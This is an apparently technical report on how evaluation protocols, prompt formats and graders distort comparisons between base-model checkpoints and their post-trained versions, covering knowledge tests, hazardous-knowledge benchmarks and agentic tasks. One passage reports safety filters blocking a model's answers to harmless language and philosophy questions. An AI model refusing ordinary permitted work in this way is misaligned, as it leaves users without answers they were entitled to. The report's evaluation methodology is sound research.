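In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic comparison of protocols so far. They tested checkpoints of 26 small models (2 billion parameters each) on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. They preferred protocols whose scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. Prompts with five solved examples beat prompts with none in 70% of paired comparisons, and using several prompt wordings generally beat using one. The cloze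 format won 76% of its comparisons and the letter format won 20%. On three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, cloze won 61% and letters won 38%. This narrower gap fits the change that Gu and colleagues saw during a single run.

At the end of training, two protocols ranked six Norwegian models in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of −0.6. The model that came first under one protocol came last under the other. The team had trained these models on different datasets to find the best data, so the choice of protocol would have determined which data to buy or build.

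Qian and colleagues recommend using the probability of the correct answer on its own, without comparing it with the other options, but this recommendation needs some care. The measure changes smoothly and did best overall, winning 93% of its comparisons on the small models. When the answers are letters, however, it also rises if a model merely becomes more certain that some letter will come next. They acknowledge that their three criteria can't show whether a protocol measures the right ability.

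Likelihood and generation scores can also disagree for a finished model. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares the two methods on a set of cybersecurity questions. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when the program compared the probabilities of the answer options and 45.7% when the model had to write an answer. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by likelihood and 85.9% by generation. Using likelihood for the "before" score and generation for the "after" score would therefore show a 41-point loss for Gemma-4 and a 27-point gain for Qwen3.6, with no training in between.

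The disagreement between likelihood scores and scores on generated answers is partly systematic, which makes it more harmful to a correction. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) finds that base models with more question-and-answer text in their pre-training gain disproportionately when they generate answers, and recommends reporting both scores. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), which ranks options as plain statements without a question format, finds that the two kinds of score diverge with model size and post-training. A gap measured by likelihood on small models is therefore a poor guide to the gap in written answers on a large one.

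### How much the wording of the prompt matters

Even within one scoring method, trivial formatting details can change the score. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) used rules to generate prompts that had the same meaning but differed in capitalization, spacing, punctuation and option labels. It tested ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

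A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same prompt does not make the comparison fair. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different format. Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting the range of scores across formats. Their search method makes this affordable by using most of the test questions on the formats that look best or worst. For GPT-3.5, it covered 320 formats for an average of under $10 per task.

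Later work found the same problem with paraphrased instructions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Mizrahi and colleagues of 20 models and 39 tasks, in which rewording the instruction changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from the grading. The study gave seven instruction-tuned models 12 prompt templates on six tests. When a program compared the likelihoods of the options, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was half a point when Gemma-2 wrote its answers freely and a second language model graded them. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Human checkers largely agreed with the second model's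 grades.

This is good evidence about tuned models, though on the multiple-choice tests the comparison changed both how the model answered and how it was graded. It is weaker evidence about checkpoints, because Hua and colleagues tested no base models. A judge can accept "mostly iron" in place of "B", but it can't give credit for a response that contains no answer. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined 50 open models and found base models more sensitive than fine-tuned ones. Solved examples in the prompt reduced the sensitivity. They measured how much a change of template altered the influence of the question's words on the answer, so their results can't be converted into points of accuracy. But the results suggest that in a gap between base and tuned scores, the base score is usually the less certain one.

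### When base models appear to beat their tuned versions

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, show how far a protocol can distort the gap. They compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions, 16 models in all, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. Their measure was pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts is right. These are the results on the school maths problems of GSM8K:

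| Model pair | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Tuned minus base, no examples | Tuned minus base, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50 | 84.84 | −1.66 | +2.57 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.50 | 72.02 | −14.48 | −3.18 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.71 | 61.86 | +5.15 | +7.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.65 | 67.93 | −29.72 | +3.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72 | 67.02 | −30.70 | +1.21 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | −32.67 | −3.86 |
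| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.59 | 69.90 | −26.69 | −1.29 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | −31.23 | −2.05 |

Without examples in the prompt, the base model scored higher than the tuned model in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 32.7 points. With eight worked examples, the base model scored higher in four pairs and the tuned model in the other four, and no difference was larger than 7.4 points. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models rely more on the form of the prompt.

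In the table, the tuned Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, scored 17 points lower on school maths than the tuned Qwen3-0.6B. This gap can't be due to a difference in mathematical ability, and it disappeared once the prompt contained examples. The most likely cause is the answer format. The tuned models had to return their reasoning and answer in JSON, while the base models could write freely and a small language model then extracted their answers.

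The sampling was also unequal. For base models, the team started each of the 20 attempts with a different likely first token and then followed the most probable continuation. Wang and colleagues' experiment with the opening "Okay" suggests how much a different opening can help. The team sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, at which a model nearly always chooses its most probable token, so the 20 attempts were probably almost identical. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, 20 independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%, while 20 copies of one attempt succeed only 30% of the time.

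The unequal sampling seems to apply both with and without examples, so it doesn't explain why examples closed the gap. But because of it, none of the differences in the table is a clean estimate of the effect of instruction tuning. Munjal and colleagues left a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

They also tested the models on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, where the base model scored higher in six of the eight pairs when the prompt had no examples. Some of those figures look unreliable, because the base version of Qwen3-8B with no examples and the base version of Qwen3-0.6B with one example have identical scores in all seven categories. Someone probably copied a row by mistake.

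Their experiment with graders is more convincing because it changes only the grader. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version under the standard grading program, but only 0.8 points higher under a second program, Math-Verify. For Kimi-K2, the tuned model led by 0.4 points under the standard program and the base model led by 0.4 under Math-Verify. That reversal is small, since 0.4 points is two problems out of 500, but the change for Qwen3-14B is large enough to ruin a correction.

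Both programs made mistakes. Munjal and colleagues read some responses themselves and found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct answer of 1/4 because the model had used a different typesetting command for the fraction. Both programs had rejected "C" where the reference answer was "(C)".

### Taking the best score across protocols

*No Second Run* scored checkpoints of 801-30B on question benchmarks by likelihood, by few-shot generation and by zero-shot generation with two answer formats. For HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, it varied the number of examples and whether the model continued a function's opening lines or followed an instruction. The ranking of these protocols changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, so a curve from any single one would have mixed progress in programming with changes in how well the format suited the model. The paper therefore used the highest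 score for each benchmark at each checkpoint.

This extends the OLMES rule to more protocols, for a similar reason. A format can make a model fail a question it could otherwise have answered, but is much less likely to make it correctly answer questions it knows nothing about. The highest score should therefore be closest to the model's real ability.

The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. Suppose several protocols have the same true score and independent errors with standard deviation σ. The best of two overstates the true score by 0.56σ on average, the best of four by 1.03σ and the best of ten by 1.54σ. On HumanEval's 164 problems, σ is about 3.6 points for a model that solves 70%, so the best of four would be about 3.7 points too high. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, the same calculation gives 0.4 points.

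The real bias should be smaller, because the protocols share the same questions and their errors tend to be correlated. It almost vanishes when one protocol is clearly ahead, and it does the most harm when scores are near chance. For a model that only guesses, the best of four independent scores on 100 four-option questions averages about 29.5%, which could be mistaken for slight knowledge because the chance rate is 25%.

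A simple remedy is to choose the protocol on one half of the questions and measure the score on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two scores. This removes most of the bias and still uses every question. For prompt wordings, an alternative is to take the mean score instead of the maximum, since Qian and colleagues found little overall difference between the two. The mean rose more steadily during training, while the maximum was further above chance. Some of the maximum's extra margin may come from the bias, because they don't seem to have raised the chance level to allow for picking the best prompt.

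Every score in a comparison has to follow the same rule for choosing prompts and answer formats. When the 801-30B developers compared seven base models, they took the maximum score only for Gemma-4, whose results were especially sensitive to the prompt, and used fixed settings for the other six. Gemma-4 still came last, but its average isn't comparable with the rest. The rule also has to match when measuring the gap between a base model and its post-trained version. Taking the best of seven protocols for the base model but using a single protocol for the post-trained model makes the gap look too small. A correction fitted on such data will then predict too small a gain when applied to a base score that is the maximum over fewer protocols.

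### A procedure for a fair reading

For a question benchmark, the evidence supports something like this:

1. Before the run starts, choose a short list of protocols that includes cloze, letters and few-shot generation. Use five solved examples, with the correct letters spread evenly, and at least three prompt wordings.
2. Run the whole list on every checkpoint that will enter the correction. Dropping cloze once letters start to work puts a false jump in the curve.
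3. Grade written answers by meaning, with a judge model or a carefully tested program, and read a sample by hand. Hua and colleagues had people check 50 questions under all 12 templates for each test, which is a manageable amount of work.
4. Select the protocol on one half of the questions and score it on the other. Report the range over prompt wordings next to the result.
5. Put the post-trained model through the same list, the same selection rule and the same grader, with the same number of attempts and the same sampling method. The winning protocol may differ between the two models.

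The last step is a compromise, because identical prompts would be simpler but would penalise any model that the format doesn't suit, as the JSON requirement probably did to Kimi-K2. Agentic tasks need further fixes, because a format error in them can end an attempt at the first step.

Several signs suggest that a reading is bad:

- The grader can't find an answer in many of the responses. In 140,000 responses from four instruction-tuned models, *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) finds that the share of readable answers accounts for much of the difference in accuracy between output formats.
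- The model chooses one letter far more often than the others, or scores at chance with letters and well above it with cloze.
- A much larger model does worse than a small one of the same kind on easy questions.
- A second grader or a new prompt wording moves the score by more than the difference between the checkpoints under comparison.
- The score jumps at one checkpoint under one protocol while the other protocols barely move.

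## How large the gap is on knowledge questions

Published effects of post-training on knowledge test scores range from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 38, so even a fair measurement of the base model isn't enough to predict its score after post-training. Most of the variation seems to depend on what the model has to do with a fact after recalling it.

### The early view that post-training adds almost nothing

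The first comparisons found hardly any gap. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that InstructGPT scored slightly lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, including questions about a passage of text and translation from French. Mixing pre-training text back into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced these losses.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, using the multiple-choice sections of exams written for people. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that the exam ability came mainly from pre-training. In the same report, however, the tuned model did far better than the base model on TruthfulQA, where the wrong options are common misconceptions, so a multiple-choice format does not guarantee a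 small gap.

These results are a fair guide to the chat models of 2022 and 2023. Neither model was trained with the later kind of reinforcement learning that teaches long reasoning, the source of many of the gains in newer reports.

### Paired scores from 2025 and 2026

Four recent models have published scores from both before and after post-training. For the Qwen models, *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the base scores, and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the post-trained scores as a comparison for newer models that also read images. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives both sets for its two models.

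MMLU-Redux is a corrected selection of MMLU questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions from many fields. SimpleQA-Verified questions have no answer options and require short facts, such as names and dates.

| Model | Test | Base model's prompt | Base | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | MMLU-Redux | 5 examples | 83.4 | 85.7 (+2.3) | 90.9 (+7.5) |
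| Qwen3-32B | MMLU-Pro | 5 examples with reasoning | 65.5 | 71.9 (+6.4) | 79.1 (+13.6) |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA | 5 examples with reasoning | 49.5 | 54.6 (+5.1) | 68.4 (+18.9) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | MMLU-Redux | 5 examples | 87.4 | | 93.8 (+6.4) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | MMLU-Pro | 5 examples with reasoning | 68.2 | | 84.4 (+16.2) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | SuperGPQA | 5 examples with reasoning | 44.1 | | 64.9 (+20.8) |
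| Qwen3-235B-A22B | GPQA | 5 examples with reasoning | 47.5 | | 81.1 (+33.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MMLU-Pro | 5 examples | 68.3 | 83.0 (+14.7) | 86.2 (+17.9) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MMLU-Pro | 5 examples | 73.5 | 82.9 (+9.4) | 87.5 (+14.0) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SimpleQA-Verified | 25 examples | 30.1 | 23.1 (−7.0) | 34.1 (+4.0) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SimpleQA-Verified | 25 examples | 55.2 | 45.0 (−10.2) | 57.9 (+2.7) |

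"Direct" means the model skips the long reasoning that newer models write before their answer, though it may still write out a few steps. For DeepSeek, the last column gives the result at the highest of three effort settings. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B is an update from July 2025 and presumably shares its pre-training with the base model in the table.

The direct versions of Qwen3-32B gain little, especially on MMLU-Redux. The 5-point gain on GPQA amounts to about ten questions if, as usual, the test was the 198-question Diamond set. The gains may be small partly because Qwen's pre-training data already included synthetic question-answer pairs and instructions. The DeepSeek models gain more on MMLU-Pro in direct mode, but the base models may not have been prompted to write out their reasoning, which would make their scores too low for this comparison.

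Reasoning versions gain more, and in percentage points the gain varies a lot from test to test. For Qwen3-32B, the gains of 7.5, 13.6 and 18.9 points correspond to 0.69, 0.69 and 0.79 in log-odds. That similarity is one reason to use log-odds for knowledge tests, but it doesn't always hold. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, the log-odds gains are between 0.78 and 0.93 on three of the tests and 1.56 on GPQA.

How well would a correction learned from one of these models work on the others? Adding Qwen3-32B's 13.6-point reasoning gain on MMLU-Pro to the other three base scores gives these predictions:

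| Model | Predicted MMLU-Pro | Actual MMLU-Pro | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.8 | 84.4 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.9 | 86.2 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.1 | 87.5 | 0.4 |

These errors are far smaller than the same method's 21-point error on SWE-bench Verified. On GPQA, however, the method predicts 66.4 for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which scored 81.1.

A newer post-training recipe probably explains part of that miss. The July 2025 update to the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B raised the reasoning version's GPQA score from 65.8 to 73.4. It raised the direct version's score from 54.8 to 70.4, which is higher than the original reasoning version's score. If the two releases share a base model, as their names suggest, the direct version's lead over a typical base score of about 47 grew from about 8 points to about 23 within months. A correction for questions like these therefore needs to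 specify the post-training recipe and its date.

### Recalling facts without options

Of the tests in the table, SimpleQA-Verified is the closest to pure recall and the only one on which post-training lowered any scores. Compared with their base models, both DeepSeek models scored lower in direct mode and slightly higher at the highest effort setting.

The size of the loss is uncertain because the two sets of scores come from different procedures. The base models saw 25 solved examples, and a program checked whether their answers matched the reference exactly. The post-trained models' scores are for a single attempt, with no mention of examples. A post-trained model may also say that it doesn't know, whereas a base model that has read 25 answers will probably guess.

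Comparing the two models with each other avoids most of this problem, because each comparison uses the same procedure for both. On factual recall, DeepSeek-V4-Pro led DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 25.1 points as a base model, by 21.9 after post-training in direct mode, and by 23.8 at the highest effort, so post-training changed the gap little. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes the gap to size, since a larger model can retain more knowledge during pre-training. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 5.2-point lead as a base model disappeared after post-training in direct mode and shrank to 1.3 points at the highest effort.

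DeepSeek has since stopped reporting knowledge tests for its post-trained models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports them only for the base model, on the grounds that performance on them is "largely determined by pretraining". The SimpleQA-Verified results support that decision better than the MMLU-Pro results do. DeepSeek also classes MMLU-Pro as a world knowledge test, and post-training raised scores on it by 9 to 18 points.

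Small changes in the base prompt also matter when the gap is small. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, DeepSeek used no examples in the earlier report and three to five in the later one, and the scores of both V4 base models rose by 1.3 points. That is more than half of Qwen3-32B's direct gain on MMLU-Redux.

### Studies of paired models

Developers' reports rarely treat both versions alike, so studies that set out to compare them are useful even when their tests are unusual.

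*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) used American surveys on subjects such as health, drug use and home ownership to test whether models know how common something is in a given group. For example, a model is asked whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, with "yes" as option A and "no" as option B. If it gives A a probability of 0.01 and B a probability of 0.03, its estimate of the share who have used marijuana is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. The calculation uses only the probabilities of the answer letters, so a base model isn't penalized for being likely to write something else.

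In all five pairs of models, the tuned version's average score across 94 tasks was at least as high as the base version's. Tuning raised the score from zero on some tasks and lowered the score on a smaller number. Plečko and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning doesn't substantially change this kind of knowledge.

The result is weaker than it looks, because all the models did badly. A score of 0 means the estimates are no better than a simple guess that ignores the group, and 100 means they are statistically indistinguishable from the survey. In the main results, the best open models averaged 17 on questions of this kind. Estimates worse than the simple guess also score 0, which hides differences between poor models.

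*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled comparison. Its main subject was how well one model can convey a concept to another in words. Models labelled texts yes or no on more than 1,200 criteria, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Seven pairs of base and tuned models received the same plain-text prompt, with six worked examples of simple mechanical rules. Scores measured agreement with the consensus of other models, adjusted for noise, on a scale where 1 is roughly full agreement.

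| Type of criterion | Average gain from post-training | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement had already reached a high level as models became more capable | 0.036 | 0.027 to 0.044 |
| Agreement was still rising | 0.034 | 0.028 to 0.040 |
| Agreement had levelled off at a low value | 0.008 | −0.005 to 0.021 |

Post-training barely raised scores on the criteria in the last row, which often concern identity and social groups, such as a comedian's persona or the target of a satire.

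The pairs behind these averages differ widely. On the criteria where agreement was still rising, Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.123 and Qwen2.5-32B lost 0.011. Only the Qwen2.5-32B pair passed all three checks that the base model and the shared prompt were working properly, and in that pair the base model was ahead on every type of criterion. The consensus came from post-trained models, which favours the tuned versions. But Spangher and colleagues left out criteria on which a base model's labels were unusable (about half of the criteria for Gemma-3-12B), which favours the base versions. The true average could be somewhat higher or lower, but a gap of 20 or 30 points seems unlikely given these data.

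*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of that size when the test required written analysis. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 questions with ideal answers. In one question, one speaker announces a long backstory and another replies, "Drop the lore man." A full answer must explain that this could mean "tell me" or "leave it out". Experts graded each response 0, 1 or 2.

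| Model | Base | Tuned | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.7% | 40.5% | 37.8 (33.1 to 43.0) |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2.5% | 34.9% | 32.4 (27.7 to 37.2) |

These are shares of the available marks on the 222 questions also used in a second run. In that run, the models answered reworded questions, GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers, and the gaps were 26.6 and 20.4 points. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same family as DeepSeek V3, scored 49.1% with the human graders. Ministral's reasoning version scored below its direct version, so extra reasoning training did not reliably help.

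The experiment is too limited to support Foster and colleagues' inference that a model needs post-training to do expert linguistic analysis. Each model received a bare question with no worked examples, which is close to the worst case for a base model. The base models also had shorter output limits, system instructions varied, and the human graders could see which model had written each answer. The intervals reflect only the choice of questions, not these other problems. Blank answers don't explain the low scores, since both base models still scored just 2.9% on the questions that every model answered.

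### Picking an answer and working one out

Together, the three studies suggest that the gap is small when a model picks an answer and large when it must write one or reason its way to it. They can't establish this alone, because the study with the large gap also had the least suitable prompts for base models. Worked examples might narrow that gap, since Munjal and colleagues found that they could close gaps of 30 points on school maths.

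The explanation fits better when the tests being compared cover the same subject. Foster and colleagues cite MultiBLiMP, which checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Instruction tuning can lower scores on this test. They also cite Hu and Levy (2023), who found that models could recognise grammatical distinctions more reliably than they could answer explicit questions about them. So on questions about language, tuning may slightly reduce a model's ability to choose the right sentence and still add more than 30 points when the model has to explain the choice.

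The DeepSeek V3 base model scored 87.2% on MMLU with five examples in the Qwen team's tests, but it earned 2.7% of the marks on LALA. The two tests cover different subjects, but a model that can answer most university-level exam questions presumably has some knowledge of *Othello*.

SimpleQA-Verified requires a written answer, yet post-training changed scores there by only a few points at high effort and lowered them in direct mode. A base model that has seen examples can easily write a name or a date, but it seems to have trouble with long answers of a kind that the prompt hasn't demonstrated.

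Picking an answer can also produce a large gap if the choice depends on a calculation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compared base and tuned Qwen3 models on two choices between words. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an". The tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" when the verb depended on a number they had to work out. The base models could do the arithmetic, because they wrote the correct number even after the wrong verb, but they didn't use the result in time to choose the right verb. GPQA may be similar, since it is multiple-choice but many of its questions need several steps of scientific reasoning before the options help.

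DeepSeek-V4-Pro's effort settings allow a further check because they use the same weights. Between direct mode and maximum effort, its score rose by 4.6 points on MMLU-Pro, 17.2 points on GPQA Diamond, and 30.0 points (from 7.7% to 37.7%) on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. We would expect this pattern if reasoning matters most on questions that take several steps.

But the SimpleQA-Verified score also rose, from 45.0% to 57.9%, with nearly all of the gain coming between the middle and highest settings. Long reasoning can recover some facts that a quick answer misses, perhaps because the model generates several candidate answers and checks them against other facts it can recall. A base score is therefore not quite an upper limit on recall.

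A better version of the explanation is that the gap grows with how much work a model must do to get from the stored fact to the graded answer. A cleaner test would be to give base models LALA's questions with a few worked analyses and equal output limits, then ask the same questions as multiple choice. If the worked analyses alone raised the base models to 30% or 40%, most of the LALA gap would come from the form of the answers.

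### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Developers often use multiple-choice questions to test for dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced a well-known set covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For questions that need only recall, a fair score from a finished base model should already be close to the score after post-training. A high score at that point is therefore a reason to act without waiting for post-training results.

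Questions that require working something out need a larger correction. Suppose a base model scores 60% on such a test. The log-odds gains from the Qwen3 models would give these predictions:

| Gain borrowed from | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, direct | 64% to 67% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 75% to 77% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B on GPQA, reasoning | 88% |

Safety planning should use the last row unless someone has sorted the questions and found that few need reasoning. A mid-run checkpoint's score also needs an allowance for the rest of pre-training.

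Even a well-corrected multiple-choice score is a poor measure of how useful a model's written advice would be, and MMLU scores predict open-ended performance only weakly. But before post-training, a written test can mislead even more, as DeepSeek V3's base score on LALA did. If a checkpoint does well on multiple-choice questions about a dangerous subject but writes useless answers about it, the multiple-choice score is the better warning of what the model could do after post-training.

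Refusals also complicate the comparison. In the second LALA run, safety filters blocked 47 of Claude Fable 5's responses, even though the questions were about language and philosophy. On questions about weapons, a tuned model will probably refuse far more often, and its score may fall below the base model's. A correction fitted to such pairs would wrongly predict that post-training removes dangerous knowledge. The knowledge is still in the weights, and someone who steals them could train the refusals away. The post-trained scores used to fit a correction should come from a version without refusal training. If no such version exists, comparing the probabilities of the answer letters avoids outright refusals, though safety training may still shift those probabilities.

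## Agentic tasks, where base models score near zero

A single answer is often enough to show that a base model has learned a fact. An agentic task, such as fixing a bug in a large program, takes dozens of actions, and one bad action can ruin the attempt. Many base models therefore score at or near zero on these tasks, even when their post-trained versions solve most of them. Agentic tasks need the largest correction, even though their base scores provide the least information.

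### How small error rates add up

The formula for exact-match answers, which can make steady progress look like a sudden jump, also applies to agentic tasks. If a task takes t independent steps, each succeeds with probability p and the agent can't repair a mistake, then

probability of success = p^t

| Success rate per step | Success on a 30-step task | Task length with a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
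| 80% | 0.1% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 4% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 21% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 74% | 69 steps |

Cutting the failure rate per step from 20% to 10% is a large improvement, but on 30-step tasks it raises the score only from 0.1% to 4%. Halving the failure rate again raises it to 21%. This is the floor effect, where real differences in ability hardly show in scores near zero. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasises that, by the same arithmetic, a small gain in reliability per step makes much longer tasks possible when reliability is already high. Raising it from 95% to 99% makes the manageable task about five times as long.

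Real agents don't follow the formula exactly, and the evidence that long tasks are harder than it predicts is mixed. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after an error. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks, so the formula predicts 33.0% on tasks about four times as long, but it solved only 22.2%. However, the ten models averaged 76.3% on the short tasks and 50.5% on the long ones, where the formula predicts about 34%. Averaging over models with different success rates accounts for some of the gap between 50.5% and 34%.

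*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a related rule, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. Ord has since abandoned the rule in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because failure rates seem to fall as a task continues. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that a curve of success against task length can't establish this decline. If some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, agents tend to fail the hard ones early, and the attempts still going are mostly on easy ones. The failure rate then appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. So the rule explains why base models score near zero, but it is too crude to convert a base score into a prediction.

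### What a score of zero rules out

If an agent fails all of N independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/N, a rate at which N straight failures would happen 5% of the time. A score of zero is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to 3% on 100 tasks, or 0.6% on 500. If each task takes 30 steps that must all succeed, and each step is independent and equally likely to succeed, a 0.6% success rate corresponds to 84% per step. A model that scores zero on 500 such tasks might be able to do nothing, or it might get about five steps in six right.

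*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) reports near-zero scores for six base models on SWE-bench Verified when the models were given only the task statement. It also lists the score of each model's post-trained version.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 0.0% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2% | 69.2% |
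| Nemotron-Super | 0.0% | 60.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano | 0.0% | 38.8% |

Multiplying a score of zero leaves it at zero. Adding a constant gives a usable number, but the same one for all five models at the floor. Even the best single guess, about 60%, would be 21 points too high for Nemotron-Nano and 21 points too low for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Log-odds don't help either. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's true base rate were 0.6%, its gain would be 6.5 in log-odds, about three times GPT-4's gain on METR's tasks. If the true rate were lower, the gain would be larger.

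Running each task several times narrows the range less than the 3/N rule implies, because repeated runs of one task are not independent. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, in METR's data, an agent's runs of a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Eight failed runs on each of 500 tasks are therefore equivalent to between 500 and 4,000 independent trials, which puts the upper limit between 0.6% and 0.08%.

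A zero can also come from an infrastructure failure. In another of Yu and colleagues' tests, a model scored 0 while requests were overloading the server, and 0.347 when they ran it again. The missing responses had looked like ordinary failed attempts. They now limit the load and delete any empty results from an overloaded period.

### The first measurement, on GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published what appears to be the first direct measurement of the base-to-post-trained gap on agentic tasks. METR used 195 tasks from 12 families. Some required the agent to repair a server, write a small web service or solve programming puzzles. Others were more like exam questions, such as GPQA science problems with web access. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the total weight. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had stopped rising.

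The GPT-4 scores in the comparison of scales come from this study, which measured 5±2% for the base model and 30±6% for OpenAI's June 2023 version (95% intervals). Both models used the same simple scaffold, which let them run commands, and the base model's prompt also included an example of an agent at work. OpenAI's post-training improved the score about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold.

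The best scaffold raised the June 2023 version to 38±6%. It added tools for browsing and editing files, and at each step it generated eight possible actions and took the one rated highest by a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings. The eight-point gain was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent.

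METR gave two reasons its estimates might be too high. It spent only a day or two improving the base model's prompt. It also chose tasks of suitable difficulty for its agents, and kept some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeeded on part of them. This selection can exaggerate the differences between agents in that capability range.

Other limitations could make the estimates too low, mainly the estimate of the gain from further elicitation. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, where OpenAI's own training might have left more room for easy improvement. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, and it didn't try some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations.

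The base score may also be a weaker measure of agentic ability than it seems. GPQA questions made up 20% of the weight. If METR kept their usual four answer options, an agent that guessed on every GPQA question and failed everything else would also score 5% on average.

### Running a base model as an agent

The day or two of prompting matters a great deal, because Qin and colleagues later found that a protocol designed for base models can raise their scores severalfold. Their method, Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation (ASAP), treats a base model as something that continues documents and not as an unfinished chatbot. It leaves the weights unchanged. A run works like this:

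1. The document starts with the task and the first three steps of another model's attempt. The openings came from runs by Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7, and every base model got the same opening for a given task.
2. The base model continues with some reasoning in Markdown and one command between XML tags. Generation stops when the command is complete, so the model can't go on to invent the command's output.
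3. The scaffold runs the command, adds the real output to the document and lets the model continue, for at most 30 steps.
4. If the model submits its work before editing any source file, or gets stuck repeating a command, the scaffold gives one short hint. A second lapse of the same kind ends the run.

Qin and colleagues tested six base models eight times on each task. SWE-agent and OpenHands are two scaffolds used on the same 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench 2.1 covers command-line work, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions that require searching documents. Unless the heading gives another measure, the table shows the percentage of tasks solved on a single attempt.

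| Base model | SWE-agent | SWE-agent, at least once in 8 attempts | SWE-agent, number solved in all 8 | OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 | 24.20 | 0 | 4.00 | 13.76 | 17.36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 46.60 | 16 | 32.95 | 19.80 | 20.53 |
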